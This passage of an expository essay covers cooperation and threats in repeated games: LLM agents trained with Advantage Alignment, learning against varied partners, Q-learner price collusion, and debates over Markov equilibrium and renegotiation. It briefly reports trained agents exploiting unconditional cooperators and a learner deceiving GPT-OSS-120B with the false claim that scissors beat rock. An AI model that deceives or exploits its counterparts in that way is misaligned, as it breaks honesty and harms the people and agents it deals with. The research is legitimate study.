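- In Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins. Each agent draws rock, paper or scissors in private. The winner values a coin at 10 and the loser at 1, so the total is highest if the winner gets every coin. The agents exchange messages before making their proposals.

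Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's average payoff started above the mutual defection payoff and gradually fell towards it. In Trust-and-Split, agents reported their hands honestly but still requested all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with Advantage Alignment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators. Against a defector, they lost the first round and then defected. In a comparison over three runs, pairs of agents averaged a payoff of 2.96 per round with Advantage Alignment and exactly 1 without its extra term.

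The next table gives average rewards per round in the negotiation games. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the first agent named. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy agents followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators were trained on the sum of both agents' rewards and the greedy agents on only their own.

| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| **Two Advantage Alignment agents** | 109.8 | 41.6 |
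| **Two greedy agents** | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| **Advantage Alignment and greedy** | 82.0; 86.5 | 26.2; 30.0 |
| **Advantage Alignment and cooperator** | 134; 102.7 | 44.9; 37.1 |
| **Cooperator and greedy** | 68.3; 141.7 | 17.5; 50.6 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners and did much better with each other than greedy agents did. They also exploited partners that always cooperated. We would expect this from the theory, since a self-interested agent has no reason to avoid exploiting a partner that never punishes it.

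Training was not fully reliable. In each negotiation game, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and one run was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

Transcripts show the trained agents punishing and forgiving. In one prisoner's dilemma game, an agent defected in round 3 after its partner defected, then went back to cooperating in rounds 4 and 5 once its partner did. In Split No-Comm, another agent punished for two rounds before relenting. These are selected examples, so they show that the agents can reciprocate but not how consistently they do.

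In a stronger test, the trained agent was frozen and a new model learned against it by ordinary reinforcement learning, a setup similar to the one Lerer and Peysakhovich had used with approximate Markov tit-for-tat. In results averaged over eight runs, the new model learned to cooperate. The same kind of learner did find a way to cheat GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, which suggests that the new model didn't cooperate just because it was too weak a learner to cheat. After about 50 training steps against GPT-OSS-120B, the learner was winning more than its share in Trust-and-Split, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted.

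Piche and colleagues also prompted untrained models to play tit-for-tat. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the negotiation games, where a model has to judge whether a proposal or a message counts as defection.

All the games lasted ten rounds. An agent that knew this could defect in the last round against a tit-for-tat partner and raise its undiscounted total from 30 to 32, and cooperation would then unravel backward from the last round. Agents that cooperate throughout have therefore either not learned when the game ends or not learned to exploit it. Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained on games of random length, so the fixed ending seems to have had little effect on what the agents learned.

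### Learning with many kinds of partner

Advantage Alignment needs the partner's rewards during training. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) produced cooperation without those rewards by varying the partners. Their agents were sequence models, networks that process the whole history of a game, and they played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed policies with one period of memory. Each fixed policy was defined by five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

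The agents had to infer which kind of partner they had from its moves and adapt during the game. They learned to cooperate with each other under two different learning algorithms, one of which was a standard method in which each agent maximizes its own reward.

Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. Suppose Row cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after she cooperates and Column defects, 7/26 after she defects and he cooperates, and 0 after mutual defection. Whatever Column does, Row's long-run average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as his. If he always defects, both average 1. If he always cooperates, he averages 1.91 and she averages 3.73. A partner who adapts to raise his own payoff will therefore cooperate, and most of the benefit will go to Row.

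If both players use this extortion policy, neither cooperates again after the first mutual defection, and both average a payoff of 1. Each could do better by cooperating more, because the other's policy rewards cooperation. Extortion can therefore lead two adaptable players away from defection, even though it is unfair to an adaptable player who faces it.

Weis and colleagues tested the steps separately:

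1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed policies. It learned to identify its partner and move to a best reply within a single game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They trained two such extorting agents against each other. Both became more cooperative, within each game and over the course of training.

In the mixed population, the fixed policies keep the agents adaptable, so the other learners can pressure them. When Weis and colleagues told the agents who their partners were, cooperation collapsed into mutual defection. It also collapsed when agents trained only with another learner. The second comparison is harder to interpret because it removed both the variety of partners and some initial training on games between fixed policies.

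These experiments explain how the agents came to cooperate, but not what keeps them cooperating. An agent can adapt to its partner without being disposed to punish and forgive. For instance, the best reply to an unconditional cooperator is to defect, and the best reply to a grim trigger player is to cooperate without ever punishing anyone. A researcher has to make one of two cooperating agents defect to find out whether the other would retaliate.

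### High prices with and without threats

Economists face the same question about pricing algorithms, where cooperation between sellers harms customers. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) reviews this research in its introduction. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and others found that Q-learners that remember the previous period's prices can learn to keep prices high by punishing price cuts. Later studies found that learners without memory, which cannot punish price cuts, can also reach high prices. In the German petrol market, where learning algorithms spread after 2017, margins rose only when several competing stations adopted them. This fits collusion but doesn't show how the algorithms sustain it.

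High prices can persist without threats because the learners haven't discovered that undercutting pays. A seller might have tried low prices mainly when its rival's prices were also low, and so earned little from them. If it seldom tries them again, it may still underestimate their value long after its rival has raised its price. Two such sellers are not in equilibrium, since either could profit by cutting its price.

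Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners with one period of memory can get from permanent defection to win-stay-lose-shift. Their two agents share one table of Q-values, and the starting values have to be optimistic. With a temptation payoff of 4, δ = 0.9 and a small learning rate, the following values meet their conditions:

| Previous round | Estimated value of cooperating | Estimated value of defecting |
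|---|---|---|
| **Both defected** | 12 | 15 |
| **Both cooperated** | 24 | 25 |

At first the agents always defect, and the estimate of 15 falls towards 10, the true value of permanent defection. Once it drops below 12, both agents try cooperating. After mutual cooperation they still prefer to defect, so they alternate between the two outcomes, and the estimate of 25 falls too. When it drops below 24, they cooperate after mutual cooperation as well. Their estimate for doing so rises towards 30, and they cooperate from then on.

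The shared table removes the main obstacle to cooperation, because both agents always try cooperating in the same round. Two competing firms would normally have separate tables, and the first to raise its price would lose customers. In this version of the proof, the agents never explore, so they never see a round in which only one of them defects. They would punish such a defection, but only because their initial policy was to defect after every outcome. Bertrand and colleagues extend the theorem to agents that sometimes explore, and find similar behaviour in experiments with neural networks trained by Q-learning.

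The strategies the agents settle on also depend on the payoffs. Win-stay-lose-shift is not an equilibrium when the temptation payoff is 5, the usual value, instead of 4. These learners can't settle on tit-for-tat with either payoff, because each agent's action must be best after every outcome of the previous round, and tit-for-tat doesn't meet that condition.

### Forcing a deviation

To distinguish an equilibrium from a failure to learn, we can stop all learning, wait until the agents have settled into cooperation, and override one agent's action so that it defects once. Both agents then follow their own policies again. The table shows the results for pairs of agents with the same policy, at the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9. The last column compares the deviator's total reward with what it would have earned by cooperating throughout.

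| Both agents' policy | Partner's next four moves | Effect on the deviator |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | C, C, C, C | +2 |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | D, C, C, C | +0.2 |
| **Defect for two rounds after any defection** | D, D, C, C | −1.4 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | D, C, D, C | −3.7 |
| **Grim trigger** | D, D, D, D | −16 |

Two agents that always cooperate have failed to learn that defecting earns more reward. Win-stay-lose-shift agents punish defection, but at these payoffs the punishment is too weak to deter it, so we need to measure the deviator's reward as well as check whether the other agent responds. We can also use the test to see whether cooperation recovers. It recovers after two rounds of punishment, while two tit-for-tat agents keep retaliating in turn.

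A second intervention tests whether the partner's threat to punish is credible. After the forced defection, we can make the partner cooperate when it would have punished, and check whether it earns more. A tit-for-tat player that overlooks a single defection earns 30 from then on instead of 26.3, so it does better by not carrying out its threat. Grim trigger passes this test because a player using it gains nothing by withholding punishment.

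Forcing a single defection can still miss more complicated ways to cheat. Suppose both agents play the version of grim trigger that responds only to the partner's defections, and δ = 0.45. After a forced defection, the deviator's own policy makes it cooperate for a round while its partner defects. It earns 5.37 in total, less than the 5.45 from cooperating throughout, but an agent that kept defecting would earn 5.82. Training a new agent against the frozen one, as Piche and colleagues did, covers many more deviations. If the new agent finds a profitable one, cooperation is not an equilibrium. If it finds none, its search may have missed one.

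Freezing the agents matters because learning is a form of memory. An agent with no record of past play may still update its Q-values after a defection and then behave as if it remembered. A researcher who leaves learning on could mistake this for a learned punishment. But if the agents will keep learning after deployment, their slower response may also deter defection, so the test is worth running both with and without learning.

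In pricing games where firms take turns setting prices, as in Maskin and Tirole's model, a firm may answer a price cut with a lower price simply to win back customers. When firms set prices simultaneously, last period's prices don't affect current profits, so a response to them is better evidence of a history-dependent threat.

### Comparing learning rules

Garrido-Merchán warns that if a recurrent network, which can carry information from one round to the next, learns to cooperate and a feedforward network does not, the result compares classes of policy, not learning rules. The feedforward network sees only the current round, so in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it cannot represent any cooperative equilibrium, and no learning rule could have found one for it. He adds that a reported cooperation rate also depends on the discount factor and on whether the agents share a source of randomness.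 A fair comparison of learning rules has to hold the policy class and both of these factors fixed.

Several of the experiments above come close to this standard. Foerster and colleagues gave naive and LOLA agents the same one-period memory. Piche and colleagues removed only the extra term from Advantage Alignment, and the average reward fell from 2.96 to 1. In each case the defecting agents could have represented a cooperative equilibrium, so they failed to cooperate because of how they learned.

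A comparison can also go wrong when both networks are feedforward. If one receives the last round's moves as input, it can play grim trigger, because its designer has put the memory into the state. The policies an agent can use therefore depend on what information it receives each round as well as on its network type, so researchers need to report both.

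## Whether Markov equilibrium is the right benchmark

Economists who study fisheries, price wars or public investment often compute the Markov equilibria of their models and ignore the equilibria that depend on threats. This choice needs little defence if they only want a baseline for measuring what memory adds, but it needs more if they want to predict behaviour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Markov equilibrium predicts permanent defection, even between patient players who remember everything and could each earn three times as much by playing grim trigger.

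### Sharp predictions, simplicity and bygones

Maskin and Tirole defend the Markov restriction partly on practical grounds. The restriction often reduces a large set of equilibria to a few, so the model makes a definite prediction. It also lets economists isolate the effect of one state variable, since nothing else about the past can influence the players. Markov policies have fewer parameters than history-dependent ones, so they are easier to estimate from data and to simulate.

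These are good reasons to start with Markov equilibria, but they don't show that players will choose them. The restriction doesn't always give a definite prediction, since some of the resource and pollution games described earlier have infinitely many Markov equilibria, and it isn't the only way to get one. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, note that applied work commonly selects the most efficient subgame perfect equilibrium, supported by whatever threats it needs. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.9, that rule predicts mutual cooperation, which is as definite as the Markov prediction of permanent defection.

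Maskin and Tirole also argue that Markov policies are the simplest ones a rational player can use. Grim trigger is only slightly more complicated, because it needs one bit of memory. But the argument still has some force, because if remembering took even a little effort, a player would have a reason to drop a threat she never uses.

Their other main argument is that players should behave the same way in any two situations where they have the same choices and the same preferences over what follows, however they got there. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game that remains after a defection is identical to the game before it. A player who cooperated before should therefore cooperate afterwards, so her partner has no reason to cooperate.

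But identical games also have the same equilibria, which at δ = 0.9 include both cooperation and permanent defection. The players need some way to choose one, and they could use last period's moves, just as they could use the lamp. The bygones principle rules this out by assumption. Maskin and Tirole claim only that Markov behaviour deserves as much study as behaviour of this kind.

### Short memories and small shocks

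Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, derive Markov behaviour instead of assuming it. They consider games in which players move one at a time and all but at most one of them have no knowledge of events far enough in the past. They prove that every "purifiable" equilibrium of such a game is Markov. An equilibrium is purifiable if, when each player's payoffs vary slightly at random in a way that only she can see, the altered game still has an equilibrium close to the original.

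In one of their examples, an established firm faces a new potential competitor in every period. If the competitor stays out, the firm gets 1. If he enters, the firm gets 0 by accommodating him and −1 by fighting. He gains as much when the firm accommodates him as he loses when it fights, and he knows only what happened in the previous period.

At δ = 0.9, this game has an equilibrium in which nobody ever enters. The firm would fight an entry half the time, which makes each competitor indifferent between entering and staying out. He stays out unless the firm accommodated somebody in the previous period, in which case he enters with probability 5/9. This makes the firm indifferent between fighting and accommodating. Fighting gives it 1 less now, but accommodating raises the chance of entry next period by 5/9. An entry that it fights leaves it 2 worse off than no entry, so the expected discounted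 loss from accommodating is 0.9 × 5/9 × 2 = 1.

Once we add the small random shocks, the firm's choice of whether to fight in period 10 no longer depends on what happened in period 9. The next competitor will know only about period 10, so period 9 doesn't affect the firm's prospects, and the shock breaks the tie between fighting and accommodating. The competitor in period 10 does know what happened in period 9, but this doesn't help him predict what the firm will do. Because the shocks leave him without a tie too, he ignores it. Since no competitor responds to the firm's past conduct, the firm has no reason to fight, and every competitor enters.

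The same reasoning works for any finite memory. A player has a reason to act on an irrelevant event only if somebody who moves later will act on it too. If memory is finite, some player is the last who could act on the event, and that player has no reason to.

Markov behaviour in these games can still be cooperative. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players take turns to move has a cooperative Markov equilibrium for some parameter values. The state includes the partner's standing action, and after cooperation breaks down the players return to it at random, as in Maskin and Tirole's model of firms that take turns.

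The result does not cover the usual repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players move simultaneously, so each can act on the past because the other does. Suppose both use grim trigger with one period of memory at δ = 0.9. After mutual cooperation, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. After anything else, defecting is worth 10 and cooperating 9. Neither comparison is close to a tie, so small shocks leave the equilibrium intact. Bhaskar and colleagues give a similar counterexample in which the firm and its competitor move simultaneously. They add that Mailath and Olszewski's folk theorem for finite memory also relies on policies without ties.

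The assumption about memory also matters. In another of their examples, a long line of players move one after another, and each can pay 1 to give the previous player 2. Each player sees only the total number of gifts in the last two periods. "Give if the total is 2" is an equilibrium, because a player will then receive a gift if and only if he gives one. If the total is 1, the player can't tell which of the last two players failed to give. If he thinks it was the more recent one, he refuses, because his own gift would bring the total only to 1 and he would get nothing back. If the players could see the two gifts separately, the theorem would apply and nobody would give. Less information makes cooperation possible here because the total retains some information about older behaviour. The theorem can also fail if the state stores the whole history, even if that record doesn't affect payoffs.

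Bhaskar and colleagues make a strong case for Markov equilibrium when players take turns and forget the past. They give no reason to expect defection when players move simultaneously or when their past conduct is permanently recorded.

### Would players call off a punishment?

After a defection, two grim trigger players would both gain by calling off the punishment. This weakness came up earlier with price-setting firms and fishing boats. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who can talk to each other would probably call it off. The players believed cooperation was possible before the defection, and one defection gives them no reason to stop believing it.

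Farrell and Maskin call a subgame perfect equilibrium "weakly renegotiation-proof" if the players never reach a point where both would do better by switching to what the same plan prescribes after some other history. Grim trigger fails this test, because after a defection both would prefer to act as if it hadn't happened.

Cooperation can survive with a different punishment. After Row defects, she must cooperate for one period while Column defects, and then both go back to cooperating. If she refuses, she has to start this penance again. The same rules apply to Column. At δ = 0.9, the players' prospects are as follows:

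- At the start of her penance, Row expects 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27 and Column expects 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32. Column would get only 30 by forgiving her, so he won't agree to it.
- If Row refuses the penance once, she gets 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3, which is less than 27.
- If she defects in the first place, she gets 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3, which is less than the 30 from cooperating.

The plan works whenever δ is at least 2/3. No feasible arrangement could at any point give both players more than they already expect, so they could not agree even on a proposal from outside the plan. The possibility of renegotiation therefore undermines grim trigger but not cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

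Permanent defection is also weakly renegotiation-proof, but only because it prescribes the same behaviour after every history, so the players never have a better continuation to switch to. Farrell and Maskin prefer a stricter test, under which no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium may give both players more. Permanent defection fails this test at δ = 0.9, since the players could agree on the plan with penance and expect 30 each instead of 10. Anyone who rejects grim trigger because players would renegotiate should reject the Markov equilibrium of this game for the same reason.

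Farrell and Maskin's test, weak renegotiation-proofness, is a compromise on how much the past may matter. It allows a past event to move the players to an equilibrium that is worse for one of them, but not to one that is worse for both, which subgame perfection allows. The view that a sunk past should never matter would exclude all threats, and Farrell and Maskin call it "extreme".

In some other games, renegotiation does limit cooperation. If two firms set prices simultaneously for the same product, full collusion can survive only if each gets at least about 32% of the profit. Farrell and Maskin also describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 after a tie. Taking turns to win would earn the players an average of 0.5 each, while random play earns them 1/3. To punish Row, Column has to mix his moves so that even her best reply earns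 little. But her best reply to any mix earns at least as much as he can get from that mix, so keeping her payoff low keeps his low too. Both would then want to call off the punishment, so only random play survives.

Such games are exceptional. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that in almost every finite two-player game, sufficiently patient players have an efficient equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof. But the theory is not fully settled. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof of sufficient conditions for renegotiation-proofness, and corrected it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The plan with penance doesn't depend on that proof, because we can check each step directly. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes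 modelling renegotiation satisfactorily as a longstanding challenge.

### Whether simple policies are easy to find

Stationary policies are easy to write down and follow, but players first have to find ones that form an equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that this can be very hard even for coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a more lenient standard than Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared random device may choose all the players' actions together, and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. Standard methods find such an equilibrium quickly in a one-shot game, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium.

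In stochastic games, this advantage disappears if the policies have to be stationary, because finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. This is true even with two players who take turns, a fixed discount factor and a fixed margin of error. If the policies need to be in equilibrium only from the game's starting state, rather than from every state, the proof relies on an unproven conjecture. Finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is no easier, because every stationary Nash equilibrium is also a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium. Bhaskar and colleagues' case for Markov behaviour is also about games in which players take turns.

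The problem is much easier if policies can depend on the date. At δ = 0.9, rewards after period 46 carry less than 1% of the total weight, so we can ignore them and treat period 46 as the last. We solve that period as a one-shot game in each state, use the results as the values of reaching those states when we solve period 45, and so on back to the first. We can't find a stationary policy this way, because today's policy has to be the same as the one that produced tomorrow's values, and the policies for different dates may not converge to a single policy however far back we go.

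The drawback of this method is that the policy needs 46 sets of instructions instead of one. Players who don't know the rewards and transitions face a harder problem, because they must also explore the game. Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that learns date-dependent equilibria efficiently even when players lack this knowledge.

Date-dependent policies still ignore what the players have done, so these results say nothing about threats. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, show that threats can make an equilibrium easier to find. Without threats, two players in a repeated game need a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, which may be hard to find if they have many actions. With threats, they can use the folk theorem:

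1. Calculate each player's minmax payoff. With two players, this means solving a game in which one tries to maximize a payoff and the other to minimize it, which standard methods do quickly.
2. Look for a combination of outcomes that gives both players more than that.
3. Play those outcomes in a repeating pattern, and threaten to hold anyone who deviates to her minmax payoff.

de Cote and Littman (2008), in *A Polynomial-Time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, extended the method to stochastic games that two players play repeatedly. Their algorithm looks for the outcome that maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee herself.

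Littman and Stone assume that players care only about their long-run average payoff. Their algorithm guarantees a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame perfect one, so the threats need not be credible. With three or more players, threats no longer make an equilibrium easier to find. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) prove in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that finding an equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is as hard as finding one of a two-player one-shot game. Even an approximate equilibrium is hard to find, including when every payoff is −1, 0 or 1.

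All the hardness results concern worst cases, and many particular games are easy. The fishery has a linear Markov equilibrium that we can work out by hand, and permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma requires no calculation. But the general claim that players will use Markov equilibria because they are easier to find is false.

### What people do in experiments

Battaglini and colleagues designed an experiment in which Markov equilibrium and the most efficient equilibrium with threats make opposite predictions. The 129 students played in groups of three or five. In every period, each player divided 20 units (16 in groups of five) between herself and a shared stock, which carried over to the next period. A stock of g paid every player 4√g per period. The game ended after each period with probability 1/4, so δ = 0.75. Players could also withdraw up to an equal share of the stock in half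 of the sessions, while investments were irreversible in the rest.

Markov equilibrium predicts a larger stock when investments are irreversible. If withdrawals are possible, a Markov player invests little because the others will respond to a larger stock by investing less or taking some out.

The prediction reverses when players can use threats. If players can withdraw from the stock, they can punish a free rider by running it down. In groups of three, the threat of returning to the Markov equilibrium can sustain a stock of 520, close to the optimum of 576. If investments are irreversible, players can punish only by refusing to add more, and no equilibrium follows the optimal path.

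The table shows the predicted stock after ten periods and the median stock in periods 9 to 11.

| | Markov prediction | Observed | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Withdrawals possible, groups of three** | 7 | 16 | 576 |
| **Withdrawals possible, groups of five** | 6 | 26 | 800 |
| **Irreversible, groups of three** | 44 | 306 | 576 |
| **Irreversible, groups of five** | 42 | 350 | 800 |

Markov equilibrium correctly predicted which version would produce the larger stock. Its prediction was also close to the observed level when withdrawals were possible. But in the irreversible version, groups accumulated seven or eight times as much as predicted. Inexperience doesn't explain the gap, because they accumulated more in later games than in earlier ones.

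For a given stock, players also invested more if their group had invested more on average in the previous period. The estimated effect of one extra unit was between 0.2 and 0.3 units when withdrawals were possible and about 1.3 units when they weren't. This fits reciprocity, but investment also tended to fall during each game, which could produce part of the correlation even if players didn't respond to each other.

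Battaglini and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test. They ran a one-period version of the game with withdrawals and paid players the value that the stock would have had in the Markov equilibrium. A Markov player has the same incentives in both versions, but threats are impossible in a single period. At many levels of the stock, average contributions did not differ between the two versions, which suggests that threats had little effect when withdrawals were possible. The experiment is weaker evidence against threats in general, because the most efficient equilibrium is only one of many equilibria that rely on threats.

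In *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, Vespa (2020) tested a game based on Levhari and Mirman's fishery. Threats could have sustained efficient use of the resource, but people found it difficult to cooperate. Behaviour that fitted a Markov equilibrium became less common as the incentives to cooperate grew, but it was still the most common behaviour when they were large. Battaglini and colleagues report that Vespa found some cooperation when players had two actions, but not when they had three. They suggest that threats become too complicated when players have many actions. With two actions, everyone knows what counts as a defection, but in a fishery where boats can take any amount, the players have to agree on a limit and on how long to punish a boat that exceeds it.

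The rules of the game also affect whether people respond to past conduct. In a working paper on how people select among equilibria, Vespa and Wilson varied whether a player's action affected the other's current payoff, the future state, or both. When both effects were strong, most people reached the efficient outcome by basing their choices on past play as well as the state. When either effect was missing, more people responded only to the state, and behaviour was consistent with Markov equilibrium. Behaviour also became more Markovian when the players' actions determined which of a larger set of states occurred, but not when small amounts of noise were added.

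People who base their choices on the state still have to understand how those choices change it. Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, compared games in which current choices determined future states with games in which future states were random. They found that people readily took the difference into account. Markov behaviour in the other experiments is therefore unlikely to mean that people ignored the future.

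Many people use threats in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette asked people to design complete strategies to play on their behalf, tit-for-tat and grim trigger were among the common choices, along with permanent defection, while few chose win-stay-lose-shift. Threats are about as easy to understand in this game as they can be, because it has two actions and no changing state, and everyone sees every move. Markov equilibrium predicts none of the cooperation in such experiments, but predicts behaviour fairly well in some games with many actions and a changing state.
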